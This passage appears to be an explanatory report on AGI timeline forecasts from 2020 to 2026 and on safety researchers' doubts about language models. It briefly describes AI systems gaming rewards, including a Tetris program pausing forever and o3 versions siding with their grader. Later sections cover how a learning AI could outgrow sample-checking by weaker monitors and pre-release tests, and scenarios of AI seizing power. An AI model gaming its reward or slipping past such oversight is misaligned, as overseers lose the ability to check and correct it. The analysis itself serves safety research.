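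The highest of these figures, 30%, came from one of the people most worried that general AI was close. The figures also cover more than text prediction, since Perez's route included vision and action. Another participant gave an estimate closer to the question of text prediction alone, a 5% chance that something like GPT-6 would basically be general AI. So most of this group doubted that text prediction alone would be enough, and they disagreed mainly about how small the chance was.

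Even people who liked the scaling hypothesis added conditions. One self-described non-expert thought it was probably correct but expected that models would also need a memory that kept learning and a way to keep running after producing an output, so that they could review and revise it. Reasoning models later came close to the second of these design changes.

### A bet on 2030

The participant SDM gave a 5% chance of general AI before 2030, while Kokotajlo gave 39%. SDM based the lower estimate on AI researcher Stuart Russell's list of missing abilities. SDM thought the field had gained efficient search by the 1980s and basic perception by 2015, and would have language comprehension by 2025. The remaining abilities were cumulative learning, discovering new kinds of action, and managing one's own thinking over a long plan. SDM found it odd to expect these within a decade when the earlier progress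 had taken about six.

Kokotajlo objected that extrapolating other trends led to a different answer. If computing power and the GPT models kept growing at the same pace, GPT-5 would arrive in three years, be a thousand times larger than GPT-3, and perform at human level on almost all tasks involving text. SDM replied that such a model would still be an excellent text generator, not an agent. SDM considered long-term planning a separate problem, probably as hard as language, and said nobody had argued that a larger GPT would solve it.

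Another reader suggested a bet at 22%, halfway between their estimates. SDM would pay $78 if general AI came before 2030, and Kokotajlo would pay $22 if it didn't. Each would expect to gain $17 by his own estimate. SDM was willing, but Kokotajlo pointed out that if he won, he might not be around to collect or might have little need for money, so to him the bet looked like a 61% chance of losing $22 and a 39% chance of gaining nothing.

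### Different kinds of general AI

SDM counted only an agent that could plan towards a goal and carry out the plan. If separate AI services did most of the economically useful work in the world, but none of them was broadly competent, SDM would say that general AI had never arrived. Other participants would have said that it had. The organisers had left the question vague, and people filled it in differently:

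| Forecaster | What they were forecasting | Chance for existing methods | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI or transformative AI, used loosely | 30% | About 2035 |
| Perez | One model that can see, talk, act and reason | 25% | 2046 |
| Pace | Human-level AI, not defined further | 20% | Between 2035 and 2070 |
| Rohin Shah | Transformative AI | No figure | About 2045, in a later update |
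| Tim Dettmers | Human-level AI that makes no silly mistakes | None | Never, unless quantum computers allow it by about 2037 |

Dettmers worked on very large language models and the hardware that runs them. He argued that chips would soon reach physical limits on size, heat and signal speed, leaving perhaps two more orders of magnitude of gains, plus one or two from better network designs. Perez had taken his figures for the limits of scaling mostly from conversations with Dettmers. They agreed about the hardware, but their forecasts look completely opposed. Dettmers wrote that he would be "pretty much in line" with Perez if a system could count as general AI while making silly mistakes and only had to beat people on average.

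Transformative AI is another target, defined by its effect on the world. Ajeya Cotra's standard was a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, she explained that the world economy would then double every two and a half years instead of about every 25. That would raise annual growth from just under 3% to about 32%. An AI could match people at most intellectual work for years before factories, hospitals and governments adopted it widely enough to produce that growth. But a collection of narrow systems might also produce it without any general AI.

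When forecasting transformative AI, Shah at first leaned towards dating its arrival from when developers finished training the model, but later preferred to date it from when its economic effect became visible. The second date is later even if nothing about the technology changes.

Cotra's forecasts differed by about two decades depending on how advanced AI was defined. Her median for transformative AI was 2055 when someone pointed out that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "fully general AI" by 2035. She answered that 2035 seemed reasonable for what Metaculus was asking and that her own guess might be sooner. The Metaculus question required one system that could pass a Turing test, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn a difficult Atari game from less than 100 hours of play. The site's median for transformative economic growth was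 2093, and it moved to 2189 in about a week.

### Cotra's dates

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's 2020 report estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra summarised her view at the time as roughly 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. Her model combined several hypotheses about how much training would be needed.

Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked, then made a version that included a scaled-up GPT-3 as a separate hypothesis. With Cotra's other assumptions unchanged, the median moved to 2040. Taking language models seriously as a route therefore brought the date forward by 10 to 15 years, a large change, but the forecast still didn't treat general AI as imminent.

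Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method and expected AI earlier. He gave few numbers, though he had offered, not entirely seriously, the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030. An early date like this covers AI built in any way, so it isn't evidence of confidence in language models.

### Three forecasts by Alex Irpan

The thread began with a blog post by Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher who worked mainly on robots. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) defined general AI as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all (at least 95%) economically valuable work. He compared his predicted dates with ones from 2015 and explained what had changed. Irpan (2024) repeated the exercise with the same definition. Both times, he also guessed how much of the progress towards general AI would come from computing power rather than better ideas.

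| Year of forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Share from computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
| 2020 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 | 65% |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2045 | 2070 | 80% |

Irpan had already changed his view in 2020 before people began experimenting with GPT-3, but GPT-3 prompted him to write about it. He recalled in 2024 that he had changed his view mostly because larger models had succeeded, which gave the scaling hypothesis real support. His 2020 post also gives other reasons. He had expected human labelling to hold the field back, because a network ten times larger might need 4 to 50 times as much data, depending on the scaling study, and people would have to label all of it. But GPT-3 learned from text that nobody had checked sentence by sentence. He also thought he had underestimated research tools. Ten improvements of 26% each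 multiply to a tenfold gain, and ten specialists can work on them at the same time.

He changed his forecast partly out of humility. Machine learning had surprised him more often than he expected, in both directions, so he widened the interval between his 10% and 90% dates from 25 years to 35. He gave no calculation for the exact years, which he said came from gut feeling.

Like many safety researchers, Irpan still had a doubt about language models. GPT-3 had "no notion of intent or agency", and he guessed that changing its training to add them would be much harder than it sounded. He also described the most plausible route to general AI in the near future, but judged that too many things had to go right. Somebody would have to build a very useful product on a large model, the revenue would have to pay for more hardware and larger models, and researchers would have to converge on the few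 methods that improved with scale.

Irpan wrote that by January 2024 everything he had thought unlikely had come true. He had also been wrong about intent. Developers had fine-tuned models on examples of instructions and good responses, using the same next-token loss as before, and he decided that "pretending to follow intent is close enough to actually following intent". This resolves only half of his 2020 doubts, because a model that follows a request doesn't necessarily keep to a goal through a long task.

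His median date for general AI stayed at 2045 throughout. He thought it would come soon if scaling kept working and take a while if scaling stopped working, so better evidence for scaling brought only the early dates forward. In his forecast, he was least certain about whether models could learn from data they had generated themselves.

### Why Cotra moved her median by ten years

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Cotra revised her forecast to a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was a change in what she was looking for.

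In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the research and engineering in machine learning. If the field were ten years away from building an AI scientist, it would need only one more year once it had built an AI that made its research ten times faster. Automating a single field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and software provides quick feedback and plenty of examples to learn from.

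This also weakened her argument for long training horizons, which assumed that a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She had seen hardly any evidence that a model with this ability would take less computing power to train than she had thought, but a model that only speeds up AI research might not need the ability, at least at first. She therefore gave more weight to the possibility that a transformative model could be trained with about as much computing power as a language model of roughly the brain's size, perhaps with some reinforcement learning added.

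Scaling results came lower on Cotra's list of reasons. She had already given an 80% chance that the techniques of 2020 would work with a large but not astronomical amount of computing power, and two more years without those techniques stalling raised her estimate only modestly. Performance on some benchmarks had improved faster than professional forecasters expected, which she counted as a further reason, though she was unsure how much it should matter. She also found that she had underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020, a mistake that had made her dates too late.

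One finding, however, moved Cotra's forecast later. Her method fixes the size of the model from estimates of the brain and then calculates how much data it needs. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that a model of a given size needs more data than people thought, which raised her estimate of the computation needed for training. A reader found this odd, because a discovery that makes training more efficient ought to bring general AI closer. It would have done so in her forecast if she had started from a target level of performance instead of a target size.

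Other readers doubted her main reason. One argued that computing power limits research on large models as much as people do. The records on the two benchmarks that had most surprised forecasters came from fairly simple methods run at enormous scale, and removing the human researchers wouldn't make the computers any faster. This is a serious objection to the tenfold speed-up, though that figure was only an illustration. Others noticed that her figures gave a 10% chance by 2026 but only 5% more over the next four years, then 20% more over the following six. She agreed that the 2026 figure looked a bit high.

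She acknowledged that social pressure could bias her forecast in either direction. A large revision might make her earlier report look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to change her dates too little. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late and rarely that they were too early.

Cotra expressed the size of her change as a ratio of odds. A 15% chance by 2036 is odds of 0.18 to 1, and 35% is odds of 0.54 to 1, so she had treated what she learned as about three times more likely in a world where transformative AI comes by 2036 than in one where it doesn't. Between 2020 and 2024, Irpan went from 10% to 25% by 2035, which also tripled his odds, although his median stayed the same and Cotra's moved by ten years.

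### What moved other people

Using the models changed some people's minds. Branwen recalls in *scaling hypothesis revisited* that most early readers of the GPT-3 paper scoffed at the cost of such moderate gains in test scores. Half a year later, the paper's scores were the same, but after months of samples from people with access to the model, researchers were saying they had seen it coming all along.

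In *Updating my AI timelines*, from late 2022, Matthew Barnett describes changing his mind about a type of problem he had thought would be a strong barrier for language models. Using several language models, including ChatGPT, persuaded him that it was closer in difficulty to summarising a document. He attributed the update to his own earlier ignorance rather than to any major new ability in GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. He also thought he should perhaps have put more trust in a model of AI progress he had built, which forecast human-level language models by 2030 and had a median of 2037 for transformative AI.

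Mati Roy made the largest change in the 2020 thread. Roy first gave a 21% chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a 52% chance that it would never happen, mostly because humanity might die out first. Two things changed Roy's mind. In 2021, Roy noticed that "better than any human at any game" felt much closer than "better than any human at any task", even though a game is a precisely specified task. An AI that did what people wanted had seemed far off to Roy, rather than one that was merely capable. Then, in March 2022, somebody talked to Roy for hours about the scaling hypothesis. A later version of the forecast gives a 72% chance by 2070.

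Shah's later update, which brought the median to about 2045, also came from arguments. One was that AI too weak to be transformative could still speed up research. Another was that running a trained model takes so much less compute than training it that developers might get a lot out of many copies of a fairly dumb one. Shah had also become more confident that models trained with quick feedback would be enough, but thinking about regulation and reliability moved the date somewhat later. The change was smaller than it sounds, because in 2019, before reading Cotra's report, Shah had put the median at about 2040.

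Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for general AI from about 2035 to 2030 within a year of the thread. At the same time, he lowered his estimate of the chance that it would arrive before 2025, because he had learned more about how hard scaling is in practice. Developers needed a lot of new software as well as more money, and to scale up by more than four orders of magnitude they would need new chip factories.

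Steven Byrnes's views are harder to determine because his 2023 notice on *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* gives no new probability, no evidence and no list of the claims he had dropped. He had never been as firm as some readers thought. When a commenter called his answer an "emphatic" no, he replied that he didn't feel emphatic about it. He added that there were many ways to extend a transformer, such as tree search, extra memory or more feedback, and that he wouldn't be shocked if one of them filled the gaps he saw. His 2026 argument about continual learning shows that he kept at least one of his doubts.

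Nostalgebraist softened some of his criticism at the end of 2021. That year, he wrote that everyone else seemed either too impressed and scared by the scaling of language models or not impressed and scared enough.

Few of these people named a single new model as the main cause. Irpan thought GPT-3 alone didn't justify a radical change, Cotra's largest update came from rethinking the target of her forecast, and Barnett attributed his change to what he hadn't known about existing models. Pride may partly explain these accounts, since admitting to not having thought something through sounds better than admitting to being surprised by a product launch. But the accounts fit the dates, since Irpan changed his estimate before he had seen what people did with GPT-3, and Cotra changed hers before ChatGPT was released.

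### Swings since 2024

Later changes in opinion followed new models more closely. Forecast dates for general AI moved much earlier in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI introduced its reasoning models o1 and o3, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Many experts became more sceptical during 2025, then less sceptical again in early 2026. 80,000 Hours describes AI progress as much steadier than these changes in opinion, with AI getting a bit more useful every month.

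Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives the example of the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession" two months later. Wiblin had recorded a video on why experts had moved their dates for AGI later, but another shift was well under way by the time he published it. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reminded readers that his group had promised to move its dates in both directions.

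People can guard against such swings by saying in advance what would change their minds. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue between Cotra, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, all three agreed that much better transfer between tasks would bring their dates forward substantially, for example if an AI trained on one genre of video game then learned another very quickly. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to this, although its training was far broader than one genre.

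### Todd's scoring

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. The general public did worst, along with superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

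Todd also underestimated progress, despite being more optimistic than most. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

In an earlier discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, he had given little weight to superforecasters' estimates from 2022, because they predated ChatGPT and included badly wrong forecasts of computing power. He also thought that skill at predicting political events over the next year or so might not carry over to a new technology. Another participant suspected that company leaders always predict the breakthrough is the same number of years away. Todd's results suggest that their short-term forecasts, at least, were fairly good.

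The scoring doesn't cover the LessWrong forecasters of 2020 as a group. It also deals with results measurable within 18 months, such as revenue and test scores, so it doesn't test anyone's date for general AI. Someone could have forecast far too low a score on FrontierMath and still be right that general AI needs something language models lack. Half the probability in the combined 2020 forecast falls after June 2047, and the bet SDM was willing to make with Kokotajlo would run until 2030.

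## Why do some safety researchers still doubt it?

Steven Byrnes suggested in 2020 that transformers might never be enough for general AI. He now works full-time on AI safety and still expects language models to stop short of general AI, which he expects to be extremely dangerous. He estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance instead picture language models improving smoothly until they become superintelligent.

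### Doubting language models while fearing AI

People outside the field often take such doubts as a reason to relax. Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, called this a mistake. He uses "LLM plateau-ist" to mean someone who thinks large language models will stop improving before they become transformative AI. That view is about one method of building AI, but the worry that a very capable AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous is older than GPT and applies whatever the method.

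Byrnes complained about two essays that confused these claims. Venkatesh Rao had argued that an AI would need a robot body to become a powerful agent, and treated this as more or less enough to dismiss the danger. Byrnes replied that if AIs need robot bodies, somebody will give them some. Sarah Constantin agreed that general AI is possible, that by default it would kill everyone, and that making it value human life is hard. She doubted only that it would come soon and from scaling language models, yet she called her essay "Why I am not an AI doomer".

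The doubt affects timing, but not by much. In April 2023, Byrnes felt fairly safe ruling out transformative AI that year and thought it unlikely in 2024. He was less sure the further ahead he looked, because 10 or 20 years is long enough for people to invent a new method, refine it and scale it up.

Language models might also be dangerous without ever becoming general AI. *Slopworld 2035*, a story with an accompanying analysis, describes a future in which hype, greed and overconfidence let AI that is dumber than people destroy humanity. Byrnes worries that a language model might seize power despite its weaknesses, though he would bet against it.

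In June 2026 he added a note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* saying that he basically stood by it but regretted the word "plateau". Chess programs haven't levelled off, since each version of Stockfish easily beats the one before, but they aren't going to take over the world. He now says that language models may likewise keep getting better at some things while always remaining bad at others that matter for transforming the world. The same month, a reader asked whether he doubted only plain text predictors, which nobody expected to become general AI by themselves. He answered that he also meant language models with ever more reinforcement learning.

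This version of his view is harder to test, because only successes in the areas where he expects failure count against it. He has given one concrete example of such a success, an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. But he has never published his full case against language models and doesn't plan to, because he fears that if his ideas about what they lack are right, publishing them would help somebody build the dangerous kind of AI sooner. That policy is consistent with his beliefs, but it means others can't check much of his reasoning.

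### A brain in a basement

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects "brain-like AGI" to replace language models. This would be a reinforcement learning agent of the kind he described in 2021, modelled on how he thinks the human brain learns. He expects it to "foom", which is slang for going from unimpressive to superintelligent almost at once.

Byrnes's main evidence that such a method exists is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks it runs more or less one learning procedure throughout. The instructions for building a brain also have to fit into a fairly small genome. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet and that language models lack.

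He guesses that human-level AI would need about one gaming graphics chip, even for training, and a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the new method would need about 2 × 10^22, or about a fifteenth of GPT-3's total. Ten data-centre chips doing 10^15 operations a second each would finish in 23 days, close to his guess of a couple of weeks. The estimate depends on his views on what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the essay.

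Byrnes also expects hardly any warning. A language model easily gains a great deal of ability by imitating people, but a brain-like AI would have to learn from nothing, as AlphaZero did at Go. The hard part for AlphaZero was reaching a skilled player's level, and it then took little extra work to far surpass every human. Byrnes therefore thinks that a brain-like AI would look irrelevant until shortly before it became superintelligent. He expects the transition to take zero to two years and up to 30 person-years of research, while in the *AI 2027* scenario language models need millions of person-years for a similar one. He says the method will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", which from June 2025 means between 2030 and 2050.

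In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt replied that developers would first have a worse version of the new method, run it on huge clusters, and probably combine it with language models, so progress would look more continuous. He also doubted that a simple core would be quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain most of how modern language models work, but researchers still took many years to develop them.

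Greenblatt also quantified the Go comparison. Suppose a skilled player is 2 standard deviations above the median player, and a strongly superhuman program is 7.5 above it. From AlphaZero's rate of improvement, he estimated that closing this gap takes 30 to 300 times more computing power. For AI at the level of the best people, he expects each tenfold increase in computing power to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, gaining the same 5.5 standard deviations would take about 4.6 tenfold increases, or nearly 40,000 times more computing power.

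Even that wouldn't cause much delay if Byrnes is right about the starting point. Forty thousand times 2 × 10^22 is 8 × 10^26 operations, slightly less than the training runs Greenblatt already expected soon. But Greenblatt thinks an early version might need a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts. By his estimate of a lifetime, that is 3 × 10^26 operations, which only a large company could afford, and there would be little room to scale up quickly from there. They mostly disagree about how efficient the first working version would be, which nobody can measure yet because none exists.

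### Ruthenis's predictions

Thane Ruthenis reached a similar conclusion by looking at what language models could do. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) predicted that no known way of improving them would lead to general AI. He thought somebody would find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and that by default everyone would then die within a year. Unlike Byrnes, he made many predictions that people could check fairly soon. The table compares the main ones with developments described in earlier sections.

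| Prediction, March 2025 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 bring subtle improvements and nothing paradigm-shifting | GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week |
| Models trained by reinforcement learning fail reliably outside their training tasks | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup, on games it had never seen |
| That training doesn't carry over much to work that is hard to check | METR found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful |
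| FrontierMath is probably beaten by the end of 2025, but possibly not for years | The best score reached 94% by September 2026 |
| Very long chains of thought probably don't lead to "math being solved" | AI has settled several famous problems, but P versus NP is open |
| Reports of AI innovating by itself turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | A Claude model found a new algorithm for 3-SAT with no human input |
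| By the 2030s there are no broad agents or autonomous "10x engineers" | Not yet due, but Claude rewrote 535,000 lines of code in 11 days with one engineer supervising |

Ruthenis's first prediction, about size alone, is still untested because the model names have changed meaning. He used GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 to mean models about 1,000 and 10,000 times larger in scale that OpenAI might train by 2029, but OpenAI has since given those names to models that also rely heavily on reinforcement learning. However, he also predicted that reinforcement learning would produce only reliable tools for fixed tasks, and the unfamiliar games count strongly against that.

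He was most wrong about innovation. He had examined three reports of AI making discoveries and found good reasons to distrust them. In one, the scientists had picked a problem they already knew was ready to be solved, then chosen the right hypothesis from several the model offered. That objection doesn't apply to the 3-SAT and Riemann hypothesis results, because people had identified those problems as important long before and a computer checked the proofs. He was partly right about cherry-picking, since OpenAI's 372 solutions came from a list of problems on which its model failed more than 90% of the time, but a low success rate doesn't make the successes misleading.

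Ruthenis wrote in *A Bear Case* that if AI solved mathematics, he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might no longer hold. He didn't define "solved", but a model that fails on most open problems hasn't solved mathematics. Still, AI has come much closer to solving it than he expected, which by his own reasoning weakens his predictions for the 2030s.

He also argued that if language models had even the beginnings of real agency, the crude AutoGPT programs of early 2023 would have brought it out. But even simpler programs later worked with better-trained models. Either the earlier models already had some agency that AutoGPT failed to bring out, or later training added it. In both cases, AutoGPT's failure was poor evidence about what later models would do.

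His strongest prediction is about work that is hard to check. He had also complained that METR's tasks were unrealistically tidy. Naam found a large gap between METR's trend and results inside companies, which gives this complaint some support. His remaining case is therefore close to Ngo's 2020 point that training rewards a model only on tasks somebody can set and score.

### Three replies and the sceptics' answers

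Many people think the record of such objections is enough to answer them, because they have watched critics name something a language model couldn't do and then watched a later model do it. Even people close to the measurements have been too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a METR employee describes forecasting AI's progress in software engineering on 14 January 2026 and finding the forecasts "much too conservative" by the following month.

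In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote that scaling language models was working and had shown no sign of slowing down, but could still stop working. He recommended wide margins of error because nobody can point to a clear limit. This reasoning counts against both confident sceptics and people who are sure that no limit exists.

Byrnes can answer that a long run of successes is good evidence about the kinds of task in the run. Forty years of progress in chess programs, for example, gave people good reason to expect better chess, but not to expect a chess program that could run a company. However, language models can do a much wider range of tasks than chess programs, and the list of things they can't do has become much shorter since 2023. One reader defended Ruthenis for naming only tests that would come close to proving general AI, arguing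 that people have often wrongly thought a task needed general intelligence. The reader admitted that people who wait for such tests may not see general AI coming until the last moment.

A second reply is that developers could add the missing method to a language model instead of replacing it. Scott Alexander makes a version of this argument in Astral Codex Ten. New methods have usually allowed scaling to continue after an old one stopped producing gains, so he expects the next one to start at the level where language models stop improving, and progress to continue at about the same rate. Byrnes expects nearly the opposite, a method that does worse than language models at everything useful until it suddenly overtakes them.

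His argument about continual learning doesn't rule out adding a program that gathers new data and keeps retraining a language model on it, and he said in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that such a program might exist. The learning would then come from that program, not from anything the model had picked up by imitation. That is a fair point about the source of the learning, but the result would be general AI with a language model inside it, which is all that many of his opponents predict. In June 2026 another sceptic, who also expected language models with more reinforcement learning to fall short, thought a missing breakthrough would make little practical difference because people would probably find it quickly. This sceptic thought the best models were already superhuman in important ways, and that one with its weak spots filled in would count as a weak superintelligence.

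The third reply is that AI will find the missing method. In a comment on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, a reader who agreed that language models would level off imagined an automated process that would try millions of ideas while working through all the published papers and code. Byrnes compared language models to PyTorch, a widely used programming toolkit that makes researchers more productive but doesn't do the research. In June 2026 he still thought language models would always be worse than people at inventing a new kind of AI.

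Later events have weakened this answer. In 2025, Byrnes cited the Riemann hypothesis as an example of how a valuable idea can stay undiscovered for a long time, since nobody had claimed the $1 million prize for proving it. Claude proved it 17 months later, starting from two ideas by a mathematician. Byrnes had also suggested that the proof might be short and elegant, like the core of intelligence he has in mind, but the first version was neither.

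A new learning method is also easier to check than most scientific ideas, because a developer can train a small model with it and measure the result. But if, as Byrnes's own theory suggests, a brain-like method does nothing impressive until it is nearly complete, an automated search would get little sign that it was making progress. He adds that who invents the method hardly matters for making AI safe, since the problems would be the same.

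### How much safety work would carry over?

Safety researchers have to decide what to study before they know which method will produce general AI. By 2022 sceptics were asking how much of the work on transformers would still be useful if another design replaced them. In 2023 Byrnes noticed that colleagues, when asked, would say general AI might well not be a language model, but then do all their work as if it would be one. One reason for working this way could be that general AI from language models would arrive sooner and is easier to study, but he suspected that some of them just hadn't matched their plans to their stated beliefs.

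In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) explains why he expects much of the work not to carry over. He argues that imitating people is why language models mostly behave decently. In his partly invented example, a model has to write a difficult proof. Its chance of a correct answer might be 10^−50 with random weights, 0.1% after text prediction, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The chance rises by 49.5 factors of ten in total, and 47 of them come from text prediction. Much of that gain is only the ability to write sensible text, so the count exaggerates how much of the mathematics comes from prediction. But it supports his point that later training mostly selects among behaviours the model got from people.

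A brain-like AI would have no such habits to select from. If it saw a man queuing for ice cream, it would learn that queuing gets you ice cream, but it wouldn't start to care about queuing politely. Its aims would come from a reward that programmers write in code, and programs often find ways to earn such rewards without doing what the programmers intended. One program rewarded for playing Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. Byrnes thinks people have compassion because the brain's reward system includes the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code for it. He spends much of his time trying to work out what those lines are.

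Two other common safety plans would also have problems. Many researchers hope to have weaker, trusted AIs check a small sample of what a stronger one does. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gives the example of a stronger AI that has spent six months building a company. Each decision depends on everything it has learned in that time, so a supervisor that hasn't learned the same things would have to redo most of the work to judge even one decision in a thousand. Testing an AI before release has a similar weakness if the AI keeps learning, because it may later work out how to do something it couldn't do in the test.

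Greenblatt thinks more would survive, including training on human feedback, research into what happens inside a network, and methods for limiting the harm an untrusted AI can do. Byrnes disputes the first. He thinks training on human feedback works because it keeps the model close to the imitator it started as, while a brain-like AI would have to build all its behaviour from the reward. Greenblatt's other two examples look more likely to survive, since people could still look inside a new kind of network or restrict what it can access, but they would have to do so repeatedly. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* warns of serious consequences for safety research that assumes frozen weights, even if developers only add continual learning to today's models.

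Some of Byrnes's worries also apply to language models. He expects them to become less trustworthy as developers rely more on rewards and less on imitation, which fits the experiment in which later versions of o3 sided more with their grader. Research on how rewards shape an AI's aims would therefore be useful whichever side is right, and is probably the safest choice for someone who can't decide between them.

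A limit on very large training runs makes sense if general AI will come from scaling, but in 2023 Byrnes thought that if it won't, such a pause would probably do harm by pushing researchers to look for better methods. He thinks tens of thousands of groups and individuals would have enough computing power to use the methods he fears, so governments could not easily enforce a limit on them. He asks researchers to keep ideas that could lead to general AI unpublished, as companies in most other industries already do with their own research, but he expects this to gain only a little time.

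A reader objected that pausing language models would also slow the search for new methods, because researchers use the models to write code and find ideas. Byrnes agreed this was a consideration but gave it little weight, and he wasn't very confident about the overall balance. The objection is much stronger now that AI agents can do a week of programming and find new algorithms.
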